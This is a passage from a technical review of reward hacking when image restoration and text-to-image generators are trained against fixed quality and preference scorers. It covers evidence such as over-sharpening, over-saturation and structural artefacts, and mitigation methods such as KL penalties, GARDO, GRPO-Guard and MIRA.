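Liu and colleagues blame the failure on CLIP-IQA's single overall number, which barely changes when a small region is damaged (averaging over patches has the same effect). FinPercep-RM therefore also predicts where the damage is. It uses CLIP-IQA to extract features at several depths, and a decoder combines them into a map the same size as the image. Each point on the map has a value between 0 and 1. Higher values mean a defect is more likely or more severe.

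The map also influences the overall score. FinPercep-RM resizes the map $M$ to match CLIP-IQA's deepest features $f_N$, multiplies the two and passes the result to a small network:

$$S=\mathrm{MLP}(f_N\odot M)$$

If the multiplication works as written, it removes the features wherever the map is zero, so the score depends mainly on the regions the map marks as faulty. When the team instead calculated a separate overall score and subtracted a penalty based on the worst point of the map, the trained model's MUSIQ score on RealLQ250 was 72.328, compared with 73.456 for the full method.

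Training the map required images with defects in known places. The team collected sharp photographs, damaged them with the Real-ESRGAN recipe and restored them with several diffusion-based super-resolution models. The restored images $I_{\text{SR}}$ can have defects anywhere, so the team pasted parts of them, cut as random shapes or along object outlines, into the clean originals $I_{\text{GT}}$. This produced 30,000 mixed images $I_{\text{syn}}$.

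The correct map for each one combines two differences from the original:

$$M_{\text{gt}}=\mathrm{Normalise}\Big(\alpha\,|I_{\text{syn}}-I_{\text{GT}}|+(1-\alpha)\big(1-\cos(f_{\text{syn}},f_{\text{GT}})\big)\Big)$$

The first term compares pixels. The second compares features from DINOv3, a general vision network, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Without the DINOv3 term, the trained model's MUSIQ score dropped to 72.123. Labels made this way count any difference from the original as a defect, even a harmless one. Natural-looking fur with its hairs in different places would get a nonzero label, though the DINOv3 term may soften the effect.

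FinPercep-RM learns from three losses. One compares the predicted map with the correct one. The second teaches it to score the original above the mixed image, and the mixed image above the fully restored one:

$$\max\big(0,\,m_1-(S_{\text{syn}}-S_{\text{SR}})\big)+\max\big(0,\,m_2-(S_{\text{GT}}-S_{\text{syn}})\big)$$

Each part becomes zero once the better image outscores the worse one by the required margin, $m_1$ or $m_2$. The third loss keeps the original's score close to the one CLIP-IQA would give it, so that the scale doesn't drift between training stages.

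The stages are necessary because the super-resolution model's progress became unstable when it trained on the complete scorer from the start. The team begins with plain CLIP-IQA as the reward. It then attaches a small decoder, trains this version on the 30,000 images and continues training the super-resolution model with it as the reward. In later stages, the team enlarges the decoder and adds trainable parts to the encoder.

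This schedule accounts for much of the improvement. DiT4SR starts at 71.832 on MUSIQ and 0.632 on MANIQA. It reaches 71.982 and 0.645 with the complete scorer but no stages, and 73.456 and 0.658 with the stages. The scorer alone therefore produces about half of the total gain on MANIQA but less than a tenth of the gain on MUSIQ.

People preferred the final model, DiT4SR trained with FinPercep-RM, to the original DiT4SR in 78.9% of comparisons for realism and 76.8% for fidelity to the scene. This is better evidence than any of the metric scores that the method improved the images. It still doesn't show that FinPercep-RM is safe to optimise without limit, because its training images contain only the artefacts of existing super-resolution models. The scorer changes between stages, but it always learns from that fixed collection, not from new images produced by the model being trained.

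### Sharpening beyond the original

A blur test only removes detail from the original image. A score that falls steadily as blur increases may keep rising as an image becomes sharper than it should be, and a standard degradation test contains no such images.

Unsharp masking, a common sharpening filter, shows how closely the two operations are related. It blurs the image, subtracts the blurred copy from the original to isolate the fine detail, and adds that detail back with strength $\lambda$:

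$$x'=x+\lambda\,(x-x\circledast k)$$

A Gaussian blur of width 1 leaves 29% of the contrast in a pattern that repeats every four pixels. Unsharp masking with the same blur and $\lambda=1$ raises the contrast to 171% of the original. A scorer that has learned only to reward fine contrast would pass the blur test, but it would also score the over-sharpened image above the original.

The no-reference metrics seem to have this fault. Yu and colleagues report that unsharp masking can noticeably raise scores on MUSIQ, MANIQA and CLIP-IQA, and so can the choice of whether to smooth an image before shrinking it. Restorations that are over-sharpened or have too much invented texture often get very high scores, although people find them unnatural. The same metrics can also give lower scores for blur that belongs in the picture, such as a soft background behind a portrait, and sometimes score a restored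 image above the real photograph. These are examples, so they show that the fault exists but not how often it changes a ranking.

Yu and colleagues found that the metrics broadly agree with human opinion about progress in image restoration. On 100 test images restored by many methods, average scores rise from the older networks that minimise pixel error to adversarial networks and then to diffusion models. The metrics become less reliable once a model already produces enough detail and adding more no longer helps. A metric that has tracked years of progress can therefore still misjudge whether the next change to a model is an improvement.

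Over-sharpening also makes it harder to detect reward hacking. If MUSIQ, MANIQA and CLIP-IQA all respond to excess fine detail, a model trained on one of them can score higher on the other two without producing better-looking images. In the CLIP-IQA experiment the other scores fell, so those models cannot have relied on sharpening that raises all three. Still, agreement between similar metrics is generally weak evidence, and human comparisons are uncommon: only 5 of the 26 restoration methods that Yu and colleagues list, published between 2014 and 2025, included a user study.

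### MUSIQ as a training target

MUSIQ has been used successfully as a training target, which shows that a fixed metric with known faults can still be useful for this purpose. *Augmenting Perceptual Super-Resolution via Image Quality Predictors* (Zhang, Rangrej and colleagues, 2025) first compared 42 versions of 20 no-reference metrics with human choices between super-resolved images, then tested the seven best on a larger set. There, MUSIQ agreed with the majority in 82.7% of the 9,421 test pairs, excluding ties.

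MUSIQ did much worse on another test. In a collection called HGGT, each original photograph comes with four enhanced versions, which people have marked as better than the original, about the same or worse. In 95% of the sets that contained a worse version, MUSIQ ranked a worse version above one that people considered about the same. Zhang and colleagues used it anyway, because only about 6% of the training sets contain a worse version. MUSIQ puts it first in about a third of those, so it would choose a bad target only about 2% of the time. This reasoning is sensible because it weights each error by how often it will occur in training. But the estimate holds only while MUSIQ is choosing among existing images.

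The team first used MUSIQ to select training targets. It cut the same patch from the original and its four enhanced versions, and kept the version of the patch with the highest MUSIQ score. Later, it also trained the super-resolution network to raise the score directly, by subtracting 0.05 times MUSIQ from the ordinary training loss, which still compared the output with the target image.

Direct training first went wrong in the way the argument predicts. When the team fine-tuned the whole network, stripes appeared in clear skies and alternating red and blue pixels along some edges, a real version of the grid pattern in the made-up example. Zhang and colleagues removed most of these artefacts by freezing the network and training only small additions to some of its layers, a method called low-rank adaptation. (People can also alter an image deliberately so that its score rises while its quality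 doesn't.)

The table compares three versions of SwinIR, a super-resolution network, on 100 test images. The first version learned from targets that people had approved. The last row gives a rough ceiling, calculated by averaging the best score in each set of real target images.

| Version | MUSIQ | NIMA | Q-Align | TOPIQ | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets approved by people | 66.39 | 5.16 | 3.56 | 0.62 | 22.30 |
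| Targets chosen by MUSIQ | 68.08 | 5.21 | 3.67 | 0.66 | 22.08 |
| Targets chosen by MUSIQ, then direct training | 70.81 | 5.29 | 3.75 | 0.70 | 21.77 |
| Best real targets | 69.64 | 5.28 | 3.78 | 0.69 | – |

NIMA, Q-Align and TOPIQ, which were not used in training, all rose with MUSIQ, the opposite of what happened with CLIP-IQA. PSNR fell, as it usually does when a model adds plausible detail that differs from the original. The final network scores more than a point above the best real targets on MUSIQ, but nearly level with them on NIMA, Q-Align and TOPIQ. That small excess could mean the network was starting to exploit MUSIQ.

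The human test is the strongest evidence, because the other metrics might also be biased toward sharpness. Twelve volunteers each compared 25 pairs of images from the first and third versions and preferred the MUSIQ-trained version 69.7% of the time on average (95% confidence interval 60.2% to 79.1%). The test doesn't separate the effects of the two uses of MUSIQ, so direct training may have contributed only part of this result, or none.

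A metric's accuracy on existing images was not enough to predict how useful it would be for training. PaQ-2-PiQ, another no-reference metric, was slightly less accurate than MUSIQ on the test pairs, at 80.6%. Training SwinIR to optimize PaQ-2-PiQ, with human-approved targets, raised its Q-Align score only from 3.56 to 3.58, while optimizing MUSIQ raised it to 3.70. As far as the published settings show, the team used the same weight for both metrics. A different weight might have narrowed the gap.

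MUSIQ may have helped where CLIP-IQA did harm simply because it is the better metric, but the two experiments also differ in their super-resolution models, data and training. Training on MUSIQ lasted only 20,000 steps, after 300,000 steps of ordinary training. The network could change only in limited ways and still had to match a target image. These limits act roughly like a larger $\beta$ in the formula, because they keep the model close to images on which the metric is fairly reliable. Artefacts appeared when the team lifted one of the limits, which suggests that MUSIQ's quality alone doesn't explain the success.

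Staying close to reliable images doesn't correct the metric's errors on those images. *Hallucination Score (2025)* examines one such error, detail that is sharp but wrong, such as feathers on a stone statue. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, compared super-resolved images with their originals and rated them from 1 for severe invention to 5 for little or none. On 276 images that people had also rated, its scores differed from the human average about as much as individual raters' scores did. Across the output of four super-resolution models, MUSIQ had a Spearman correlation of −0.23 with this rating, so higher MUSIQ scores went with slightly more invented content. A basic measure of sharpness had nearly the same correlation, −0.22. In one of Zhang and colleagues' own results, the MUSIQ-trained network turned blurred lettering into crisp, unreadable shapes.

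## Preference reward models as fixed targets in text-to-image training

Many images can fit a single prompt, so a text-to-image generator has more freedom than a restoration network, which has to stay close to the photograph it receives. In several recent experiments, researchers trained a generator to raise its score from a fixed preference reward model and examined how its images changed.

### What counts as reward hacking

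Let $\bar r_t$ be the average score of a generator's images after $t$ training steps, and $\bar q_t$ their average quality as people judge it. Reward hacking occurs between steps $a$ and $b$ if

$$\bar r_b>\bar r_a\quad\text{and}\quad\bar q_b<\bar q_a$$

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking in almost the same way. The choice of $a$ matters. If the images improve for 500 steps and get worse for the next 500, reward hacking began at step 500, even if people still prefer the final images to those the model made before training.

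In a genuine trade-off, the score rises because the images have improved in one way, even though they have become worse in another. For example, training against an object detector might teach a generator to draw the four apples that a prompt requests, but on a plainer background than before. The detector's score rises because the number of apples is right, and some users will accept the plainer background. It is harder to defend a higher score from a preference reward model in this way, because that score should cover everything people care about and is wrong if it rises when people like the images less overall.

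In a training collapse, the optimised score falls too because the generator's output breaks down, so a log of that score is enough to detect it. Telling reward hacking from a trade-off between prompt fit and appearance takes more evidence. A held-out scorer can show that something else got worse, but not whether the gain was real. When Ba and colleagues trained a generator only on CLIP's similarity score, CLIP rose by 7.3% in 400 steps and the team's prompt-fit score, ICT, rose by 6.2%. HPS fell by 2.8% and the team's image-only score, HP, fell by 4.4%. This could be a trade-off, or it could be reward hacking if people saw no better fit to the prompt. Deciding between them takes human ratings of prompt fit and of overall quality.

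Average scores also don't show how often scorers disagree about a single image. After training on HPS alone, the HPS score rose for 88.3% of prompts, but all four scores rose for only 8.0% and all four fell for 3.1%. For the other 89%, whether the image improved depends on the scorer used.

The same study includes a rare human evaluation, in which ten annotators compared images from the team's final method with those from other versions of the generator on 300 prompts. They preferred the final method to the untrained generator 76.3% of the time and to the HPS-trained version 74.2% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula then implies that people would choose an HPS-trained image over an untrained one about 53% of the time. A large rise in the score therefore came with almost no change in human preference. This is not reward hacking, but the training had little success. The estimate is indirect,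 and the team used the best checkpoint from each run.

Ba and colleagues trace reward hacking partly to differences between prompts. The best possible picture of a plain white cup might score lower than an ordinary picture of a castle, so training with the same target for all prompts keeps pushing the cup's score up after the picture has stopped improving. Their account of the mechanism is less convincing, because the loss they criticise subtracts the score from a constant. Changing that constant doesn't affect the gradient, so the choice of target can't cause reward hacking by itself.

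### Janus-Pro trained on four rewards

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, which both interprets and generates images. Janus-Pro builds an image from discrete tokens, much as a language model builds text, so the leftover sampler noise of flow-matching training does not affect these results.

The team used four rewards in separate runs of about 3,000 steps. The first was HPSv2, which the study calls HPS. The second was Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the objects named in the prompt. The third was ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. The fourth combined HPS with Grounding DINO.

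Each reward mainly improved the scores most similar to it. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered the detector's score and ORM. Training on the detector or ORM raised that reward but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA. The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains. PickScore, UnifiedReward and VQAScore (a measure of prompt fit) did not rise consistently in any run.

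Hong and colleagues treat this mismatch as a direct sign of reward hacking. In the detector and ORM runs, it could equally be a trade-off, because those generators made simpler scenes centred on the requested objects. The PickScore and UnifiedReward results are more informative, because both scorers are meant to measure overall quality and neither shows a clear overall gain.

The published curves for the HPS run stop at 1,200 steps because its metrics began to collapse shortly afterwards. Before that point, HPS was rising while other measures fell, which may indicate reward hacking. The later breakdown is better described as a training collapse. The images had vivid backgrounds and striking colours, and with further training they became over-saturated and unrealistic. Adding the detector made training more stable but didn't correct the colours.

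Training with each of the four rewards also failed to remove structural artefacts, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues call this a universal failure, but it is unclear whether training made the artefacts more common, because the study gives no human count of them before and after.

GPT-4o also rated images generated from WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge. HPS training raised the realism rating of the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro from 0.355 to 0.452 but lowered that of the 7-billion version from 0.547 to 0.475. The aesthetic rating rose for both. The smaller model may have started so low that training toward polished pictures still improved its realism. Only the larger model's result fits reward hacking well, and it relies on GPT-4o's ratings, since people labelled images only for a separate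 test of the scorers.

### Can the scorers recognise structural artefacts?

For that test, the team collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, but people had marked one as free of artefacts and the other as faulty. A scorer earned one point for giving the clean image a higher score and half a point for a tie.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Faulty image higher | Accuracy |
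|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

On 202 pairs, random guessing would score between 0.43 and 0.57 about 95% of the time. HPS and DeQA fall inside that range. MANIQA and the aesthetic score fall below it, so they gave the faulty image the higher score more often than chance would explain. The detector and ORM mostly gave both images the same score, which neither encourages nor prevents the fault. When UnifiedReward gave the two images different scores, it was right 78% of the time, nearly as often as ArtifactReward, the team's own scorer.

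The images in a pair are different pictures, so colour and composition vary along with the artefacts. For a prompt about a handbag to the left of a toaster, HPS scored the clean image 0.227 and the faulty one 0.290, but the artefact may not be the reason. HPSv2.1 did much better in Chen and colleagues' test, where the damaged image was an edited or blurred copy of the clean one. HPS may well lower its score for a structural fault when the images are otherwise the same, but not by enough to outweigh other differences. The harder test, with different pictures, is closer to training because a generator's samples for one prompt also differ in many ways at once.

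### ArtifactReward and its effect on realism

ArtifactReward asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. If $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ are the probabilities it assigns to the two answers, the score is

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

Hong and colleagues improved the wording of the question with an automatic search on about 200 labelled images, without retraining the model. In each round, the search finds images that the model misjudges with the current wording, has a language model propose reasons for the errors and new wordings, and keeps the wordings that best predict the labels. One resulting instruction is to treat irregular lighting, odd object placement and blending errors as artefacts, and to ignore deliberate artistic styles. If the tuning images overlap with the 202 test pairs, which the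 study doesn't rule out, the accuracy of 0.80 is an overestimate.

The team then repeated the training runs with ArtifactReward added to each reward. The table gives GPT-4o's realism ratings on WISE.

| Training reward | 1B | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Object detector | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
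| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and detector | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

Realism rose in every comparison, most for the larger model trained on HPS. The aesthetic rating fell in every run that included HPS, as one would expect if the colours became less exaggerated. Adding ArtifactReward only partly restored the larger model's rating for consistency with the prompt, which fell from 0.434 before training to 0.416 after HPS training and was 0.426 with ArtifactReward.

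GPT-4o was not used in the training, so it is an independent judge in that sense. It may still miss some of the same flaws as Qwen2.5-VL, and no human comparison of the trained generators confirms the gains.

### Four reward models under the same training method

Ma and colleagues used DanceGRPO to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3 in turn, with the method's default settings and 300 iterations each. They report that all four rewards improved the images. The generator trained on HPSv2 also added meaningless accessories, objects that the prompt didn't mention, and decorative spots of light. The one trained on HPSv3 did this much less, and its images had more natural colours, smoother lighting and fewer distortions.

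HPSv3's developers judged these runs themselves from sample images and published no scores or independent ratings for them. Their study with human judges, in which HPSv3 beat ImageReward 87% of the time, compared ways of selecting and refining images without training the generator.

Training runs with the same number of iterations can also differ in how much optimisation they apply. A reward that changes the generator slowly will cause fewer faults by iteration 300, even if it is no more reliable. A fairer comparison would match the runs by how much each generator had changed from its starting point.

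Later studies report that generators can exploit HPSv3 too. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes training sampling settings to raise HPSv3 scores. For most settings, the new images won more often when scored by HPSv3 but less often when judged by Gemini, a general vision-language model. For one prompt requesting a black-and-white picture, HPSv3 gave a colour image 10.95 and a black-and-white one 9.28. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) shows a high-scoring image, made after 500 steps of training on HPSv3, that violates specific requests in the prompt. Both examples fit Guo and colleagues' finding that HPSv3 gives too little weight to the prompt.

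A larger collection of human votes doesn't remove the problem. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* reports training FLUX.2-dev on PickScore and, separately, on the paper's own reward model, built from about 5 million votes. In both cases the reward kept rising while quality soon levelled off and then declined. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 judged quality by comparing images from the trained and untrained generators. The paper repeats the experiment on Ideogram-4, adding a reward for legible text.

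| Generator | Preference reward | Win rate, Gemini | Win rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 5-million-vote model | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| FLUX.2-dev | PickScore | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| Ideogram-4 | 5-million-vote model | 26.6% | 28.5% |
| Ideogram-4 | PickScore | 33.4% | 40.3% |

The judges agree that training made Ideogram-4 worse. On FLUX.2-dev, they disagree about which reward model is better, so with a single outside judge, the result would have depended on which one the team chose. The FLUX.2-dev figures are also biased upward, because Gemini picked the best of five checkpoints from each run. The study's blind human votes cover only generators trained on a combination of rewards.

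*DiT-Reward* (2026) reports that reward models trained on the same human preferences can change a generator in different ways, and attributes this to the reward models' architectures and earlier training.

### How far to push an aesthetic score

In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared seven methods of training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a fixed reward, the aesthetic score. They used each method to raise the score from 5.51 to about 6.0, then measured 12 other properties of the images. Their own method, SGPO, applies the aesthetic score only in the middle of the generation process. The table shows five of the methods, and lower NIQE and BRISQUE values are better.

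| Method | Aesthetic score (target) | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 | NIQE | BRISQUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 5.514 | 21.29 | 0.916 | 0.280 | 4.131 | 8.02 |
| DDPO | 6.004 | 20.99 | 0.897 | 0.266 | 6.967 | 11.01 |
| TDPO | 6.072 | 21.31 | 0.676 | 0.261 | 6.050 | 8.08 |
| DenseReward | 6.011 | 21.41 | 0.723 | 0.273 | 5.030 | 7.66 |
| B2DiffusionRL | 6.029 | 21.09 | 0.965 | 0.279 | 5.652 | 8.32 |
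| SGPO | 5.967 | 21.56 | 0.998 | 0.278 | 4.272 | 5.89 |

Whether training appears to have harmed a model can depend on which held-out scorer is used. With TDPO, ImageReward fell by about a quarter, and the team's sample images show a loss of both variety and prompt content. PickScore rose slightly, so it would not have revealed the problem on its own. With B2DiffusionRL, ImageReward rose and PickScore fell.

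In a further experiment, Yan and colleagues tracked the other metrics as the aesthetic score rose further. They report that SGPO was largely robust below a score of 7, with minor damage late in training, and that it stayed ahead of the other methods throughout. The range in which SGPO worked well is roughly the range that good generators reach without such training. The untuned FLUX.1-dev averaged 6.6 to 6.9 in the earlier comparison of basic and detailed prompts, although the two studies used different prompts.

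These images were evaluated only with automatic metrics. The team's human study used generators trained on PickScore, so it can't show at what aesthetic score people would start to see a decline. The results do show that training against the same fixed scorer can cause quite different amounts of damage, depending on how a method uses the scorer and how high it pushes the score.

### Which faults appear

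These researchers rarely mention blur or ordinary noise when describing what went wrong. Over-saturation is a common complaint with HPS, and *E-GRPO* (2026) also reports it when HPS is the only reward. Adding CLIP's similarity score helped, but human faces or humanoid shapes still appeared in some pictures, including one of a jellyfish in a space station. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) also describes people who weren't in the prompt and a drift toward anime. In that study, the training reward and held-out PickScore rose together at first, and then PickScore stalled or declined.

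Style can also drift the other way, toward photorealism, even when the prompt asks for a storybook illustration. The 5-million-vote model's developers found this shift, along with garbled text, in an audit of 205 failures by a version of FLUX.2-dev trained on a combination of rewards.

Some evidence points to over-sharpening. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists over-saturated colours, artificial textures and fine grid patterns among the low-level faults of trained generators. The excess detail in Wang and Yu's optimised images fits this description. A test that also sharpens images beyond the original could catch some of these faults.

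The lack of complaints about blur is only weak evidence that blur didn't increase, since people tend to describe the most striking faults. NIQE worsened under all seven methods in the aesthetic-score experiment, which suggests that the fine statistics of the images moved away from those of natural photographs, but the cause could be blur, noise or something else. BRISQUE improved under two of the methods, but it also improved on the visibly noisy images in *Banana100*, so these improvements are weak evidence that the images didn't degrade.

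In Xu's experiment, blurring a face raised its HPSv2 score by about 0.013, which suggests that a generator trained on HPSv2 might produce soft faces. But Wang and Yu's training raised HPSv2 by at least 0.060, so blur could account for only about a fifth of such a gain. Vivid colours and added ornaments may raise the score more than blur does.

### Choosing a reward model

A blur or noise test can rule out bad scorers, but it doesn't usefully rank the rest. On Xu's blurred faces, the aesthetic score penalised blur most, followed by ImageReward and then HPSv2. On the artefact pairs, ImageReward did best and HPS came second, while the aesthetic score did worst, giving the faulty image the higher score most often.

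A more relevant test would use the faults that training produces. Researchers could raise an image's colour saturation step by step, add an object the prompt doesn't mention, or redraw a hand with six fingers. A small increase in saturation can improve a dull picture, so people would have to judge where it starts to do harm. Pairs of samples from the generator would show whether a scorer still detects a fault when the images also differ in other ways. Loss of variety needs a separate check on sets of images, because every picture in a repetitive set may be good on its own.

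A reward that does better on such pairs has not been shown to be safer to train on. The three individual rewards in the Janus-Pro runs all scored between 0.53 and 0.58, too close together to reveal a relationship. A more direct test would be to train the same model separately on ImageReward and MANIQA, which are at opposite ends of the range of existing scorers, and ask people to count the artefacts.

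## Ways to keep a scorer reliable during optimisation

Every scorer tested so far has faults that training can exploit. To reduce the harm, some researchers limit how much the generator can change. Others correct the score without updating the scorer's parameters, or retrain the scorer as the generator changes.

The main experiments on the six methods below use benchmark scores, and five of the six teams also asked people to compare images. None of these experiments tested whether the reward tracks the severity of blur, noise or JPEG compression, so the claims below about those degradations are inferences from how each method works.

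### The KL penalty and its cost

A KL penalty with a large weight $\beta$ limits how much an error in the score can change the generator, but it limits real improvements just as much. For example, if the generator almost never draws exactly ten apples, pictures with ten apples will become common only if they get a very high score.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the penalty lowers the GenEval reward when training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. After 2,000 steps, the generator scored 0.94 without a penalty and 0.81 with $\beta=0.01$. Without the penalty, however, its images became noisy, with blurred backgrounds and ringing. The GenEval reward does not discourage noise or blur as long as the detector still recognises the objects.

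### Penalising only suspicious images

GARDO applies the KL penalty only to images whose scores look suspicious. It ranks each image within its batch by the training reward and by two other scorers, the aesthetic score and ImageReward. If $w$ is the share of the batch that the image beats, the level of distrust is

$$U(x)=w_{\text{reward}}(x)-\tfrac12\big(w_{\text{aesthetic}}(x)+w_{\text{ImageReward}}(x)\big)$$

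An image that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 20% on the aesthetic score and 30% on ImageReward has a distrust of 0.70. An image that beats 95%, 90% and 80% of the batch on the same three scorers has a distrust of 0.10. The formula uses ranks, so the scorers' different scales don't matter.

The penalty initially covers the 10% of images with the highest distrust. That share grows when average distrust rises above its recent range and shrinks when average distrust falls below that range. The two extra scorers only select images for the penalty and never contribute to the reward.

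GARDO also regularly replaces the reference generator, from which the KL penalty measures distance, with the current one. To favour good images that differ from the rest, it multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance in DINOv3 features from its nearest neighbour in the group. The table shows the results of training on GenEval.

| Training | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | ImageReward | Diversity |
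|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 0.83 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 0.73 | 15.60 |
| Penalty on every image | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 0.97 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 0.95 | 24.95 |

GARDO reaches the same GenEval score as training without a penalty and avoids most of the decline on the other scorers. PickScore and HPSv3 still end slightly below their starting values. The rise in ImageReward's score is weaker evidence, because GARDO uses ImageReward to help choose which images to penalise. The GARDO paper includes no human comparison.

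A counting test supports the claim that a penalty on every image prevents the generator from learning new skills. The generator was trained on prompts for one to nine objects, then tested on prompts for ten. Accuracy on ten objects was 0.01 before training, 0.09 with a penalty of $\beta=0.04$ on every image, 0.28 with no penalty and 0.38 with GARDO.

Replacing the reference generator removes the fixed limit on total change, though. If every round reached its optimum, $n$ rounds would multiply an image's starting probability by $e^{nr/\beta}$ instead of $e^{r/\beta}$, the same as a single round with a penalty of $\beta/n$. Real rounds stop well short of the optimum, but small steps over many rounds can still move the generator far from its starting point.

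GARDO might detect a generator that raises its PickScore by softening faces. In Xu's test, blur raised PickScore but lowered both the aesthetic score and ImageReward, and GARDO checks for this kind of disagreement. GARDO is less likely to detect duplicated limbs, because the faulty image had the higher aesthetic score in most of Hong and colleagues' artefact pairs.

### Repairing the limit on each update

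Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO also use clipping, which limits how much a single update can change the generator. They divide each sampling step's probability under the current generator by its probability under the version that made the image. Training stops raising the probability of a step that led to a good image once this ratio passes a limit slightly above 1, and stops lowering the probability of a step that led to a bad image once the ratio drops past a limit slightly below 1.

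Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, report that the upper limit hardly ever takes effect. Each sampling step draws from a bell curve. If training has moved the centre of that curve by $\Delta\mu$, the step's random noise is $\epsilon$ and its spread is $s$, the ratio is

$$\log r=-\frac{\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2}{2s^2}-\frac{\Delta\mu\cdot\epsilon}{s}$$

The squared term is never positive, so any movement of the centre tends to push the ratio below 1. Good steps then seldom reach the upper limit, so training can keep reinforcing them. GRPO-Guard cancels the squared term and multiplies the remainder by $s$, which leaves $-\Delta\mu\cdot\epsilon$. This has a mean of zero, and its spread no longer depends directly on $s$, so one pair of limits works better across all steps. The method also reduces the variation in update size between noise levels from about twentyfold to about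 2.5-fold.

The table shows the average of the HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward scores after training, scaled so that the untrained generator scores 1. In each row, the two methods ended with nearly the same training reward.

| Generator | Training reward | Ordinary clipping | GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Text accuracy | 0.88 | 0.99 |
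| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev | GenEval | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Text accuracy | 0.96 | 1.02 |

People who compared 100 pairs of images also preferred GRPO-Guard on image quality and overall. The method adds little computation because it needs no extra scorer, although the clipping limits and learning rate need new settings. It does not correct the scorer's own errors, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so more cautious updates can still take the generator in the wrong direction. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GenEval, the average score remained 11% below the untrained generator's.

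### Staying close in noise or in images

Some methods raise a score by adjusting the random noise the generator starts from, separately for each image, instead of training the generator. This can also cause reward hacking, so one such method, Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), keeps the noise from becoming too unusual.

In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that this limit on the noise is misplaced, because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different image. The generator applies its network many times, and each step can amplify the change. If each of ten steps doubled it, a change of 0.001 would grow to about 1.

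MIRA penalises the KL divergence between the images that the original noise would produce and those that the adjusted noise would produce. The exact divergence is too hard to compute, so MIRA estimates it. For each of the two sampling paths, it squares the size of the network's denoising signal at every step, weights the square by the noise variance and adds up the results. The penalty is the original path's total minus the adjusted path's total, all multiplied by $\beta$.

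This is a crude measure of distance, since two very different pictures could have the same total. DNO's drift grew steadily while MIRA's stayed near zero, but MIRA is built to keep this drift low. CMMD, a separate measure of distance between sets of images, gives better evidence. Compared with 900 images from the unmodified generator, DNO's images scored 0.281 and MIRA's scored 0.063, where lower means closer.

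In one study, 100 participants preferred MIRA's images to DNO's 80.3% of the time when both methods raised the aesthetic score on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The figure was only 55.8% on the newer SDXL with HPSv2 as the reward, so the advantage may depend heavily on the generator and scorer. MIRA is also slow because it adjusts each image over 50 rounds, and every round runs a complete 100-step generation.

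Zhai and colleagues also tried rewards that are easy to exploit. DNO produced almost black images when the reward was darkness, and a nearly blank image when the reward was a small JPEG file. With the JPEG reward, a version of MIRA kept the animal that the prompt requested. The reward was the file size itself, so this experiment didn't test how a scorer responds to JPEG damage.

Their argument probably applies to some forms of training too. Low-rank adaptation helped when Zhang and colleagues trained on MUSIQ, but it restricts the network's parameters, and a small change in parameters can still produce a large change in the images. A KL penalty compares the distributions of the generator's outputs, which is closer to measuring how much the images change.

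### Adjusting the score for confidence

An early correction, TextNorm, lowers an image's score when the scorer can't tell which of several similar prompts the image fits. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, had a language model write prompts close to the original but with a different meaning, such as "three dogs" instead of "two dogs". If $c_0$ is the original prompt and $c_1,\dots,c_m$ are the alternatives, the corrected score is

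$$r'(x,c_0)=\frac{e^{r(x,c_0)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=0}^{m}e^{r(x,c_j)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ sets how much small differences count. Suppose an image scores 1.0 for the original prompt and $\tau=0.1$. If two alternatives score 0.9 and 0.8, the corrected score is 0.67. If they score 0.5 and 0.2, it is 0.99.

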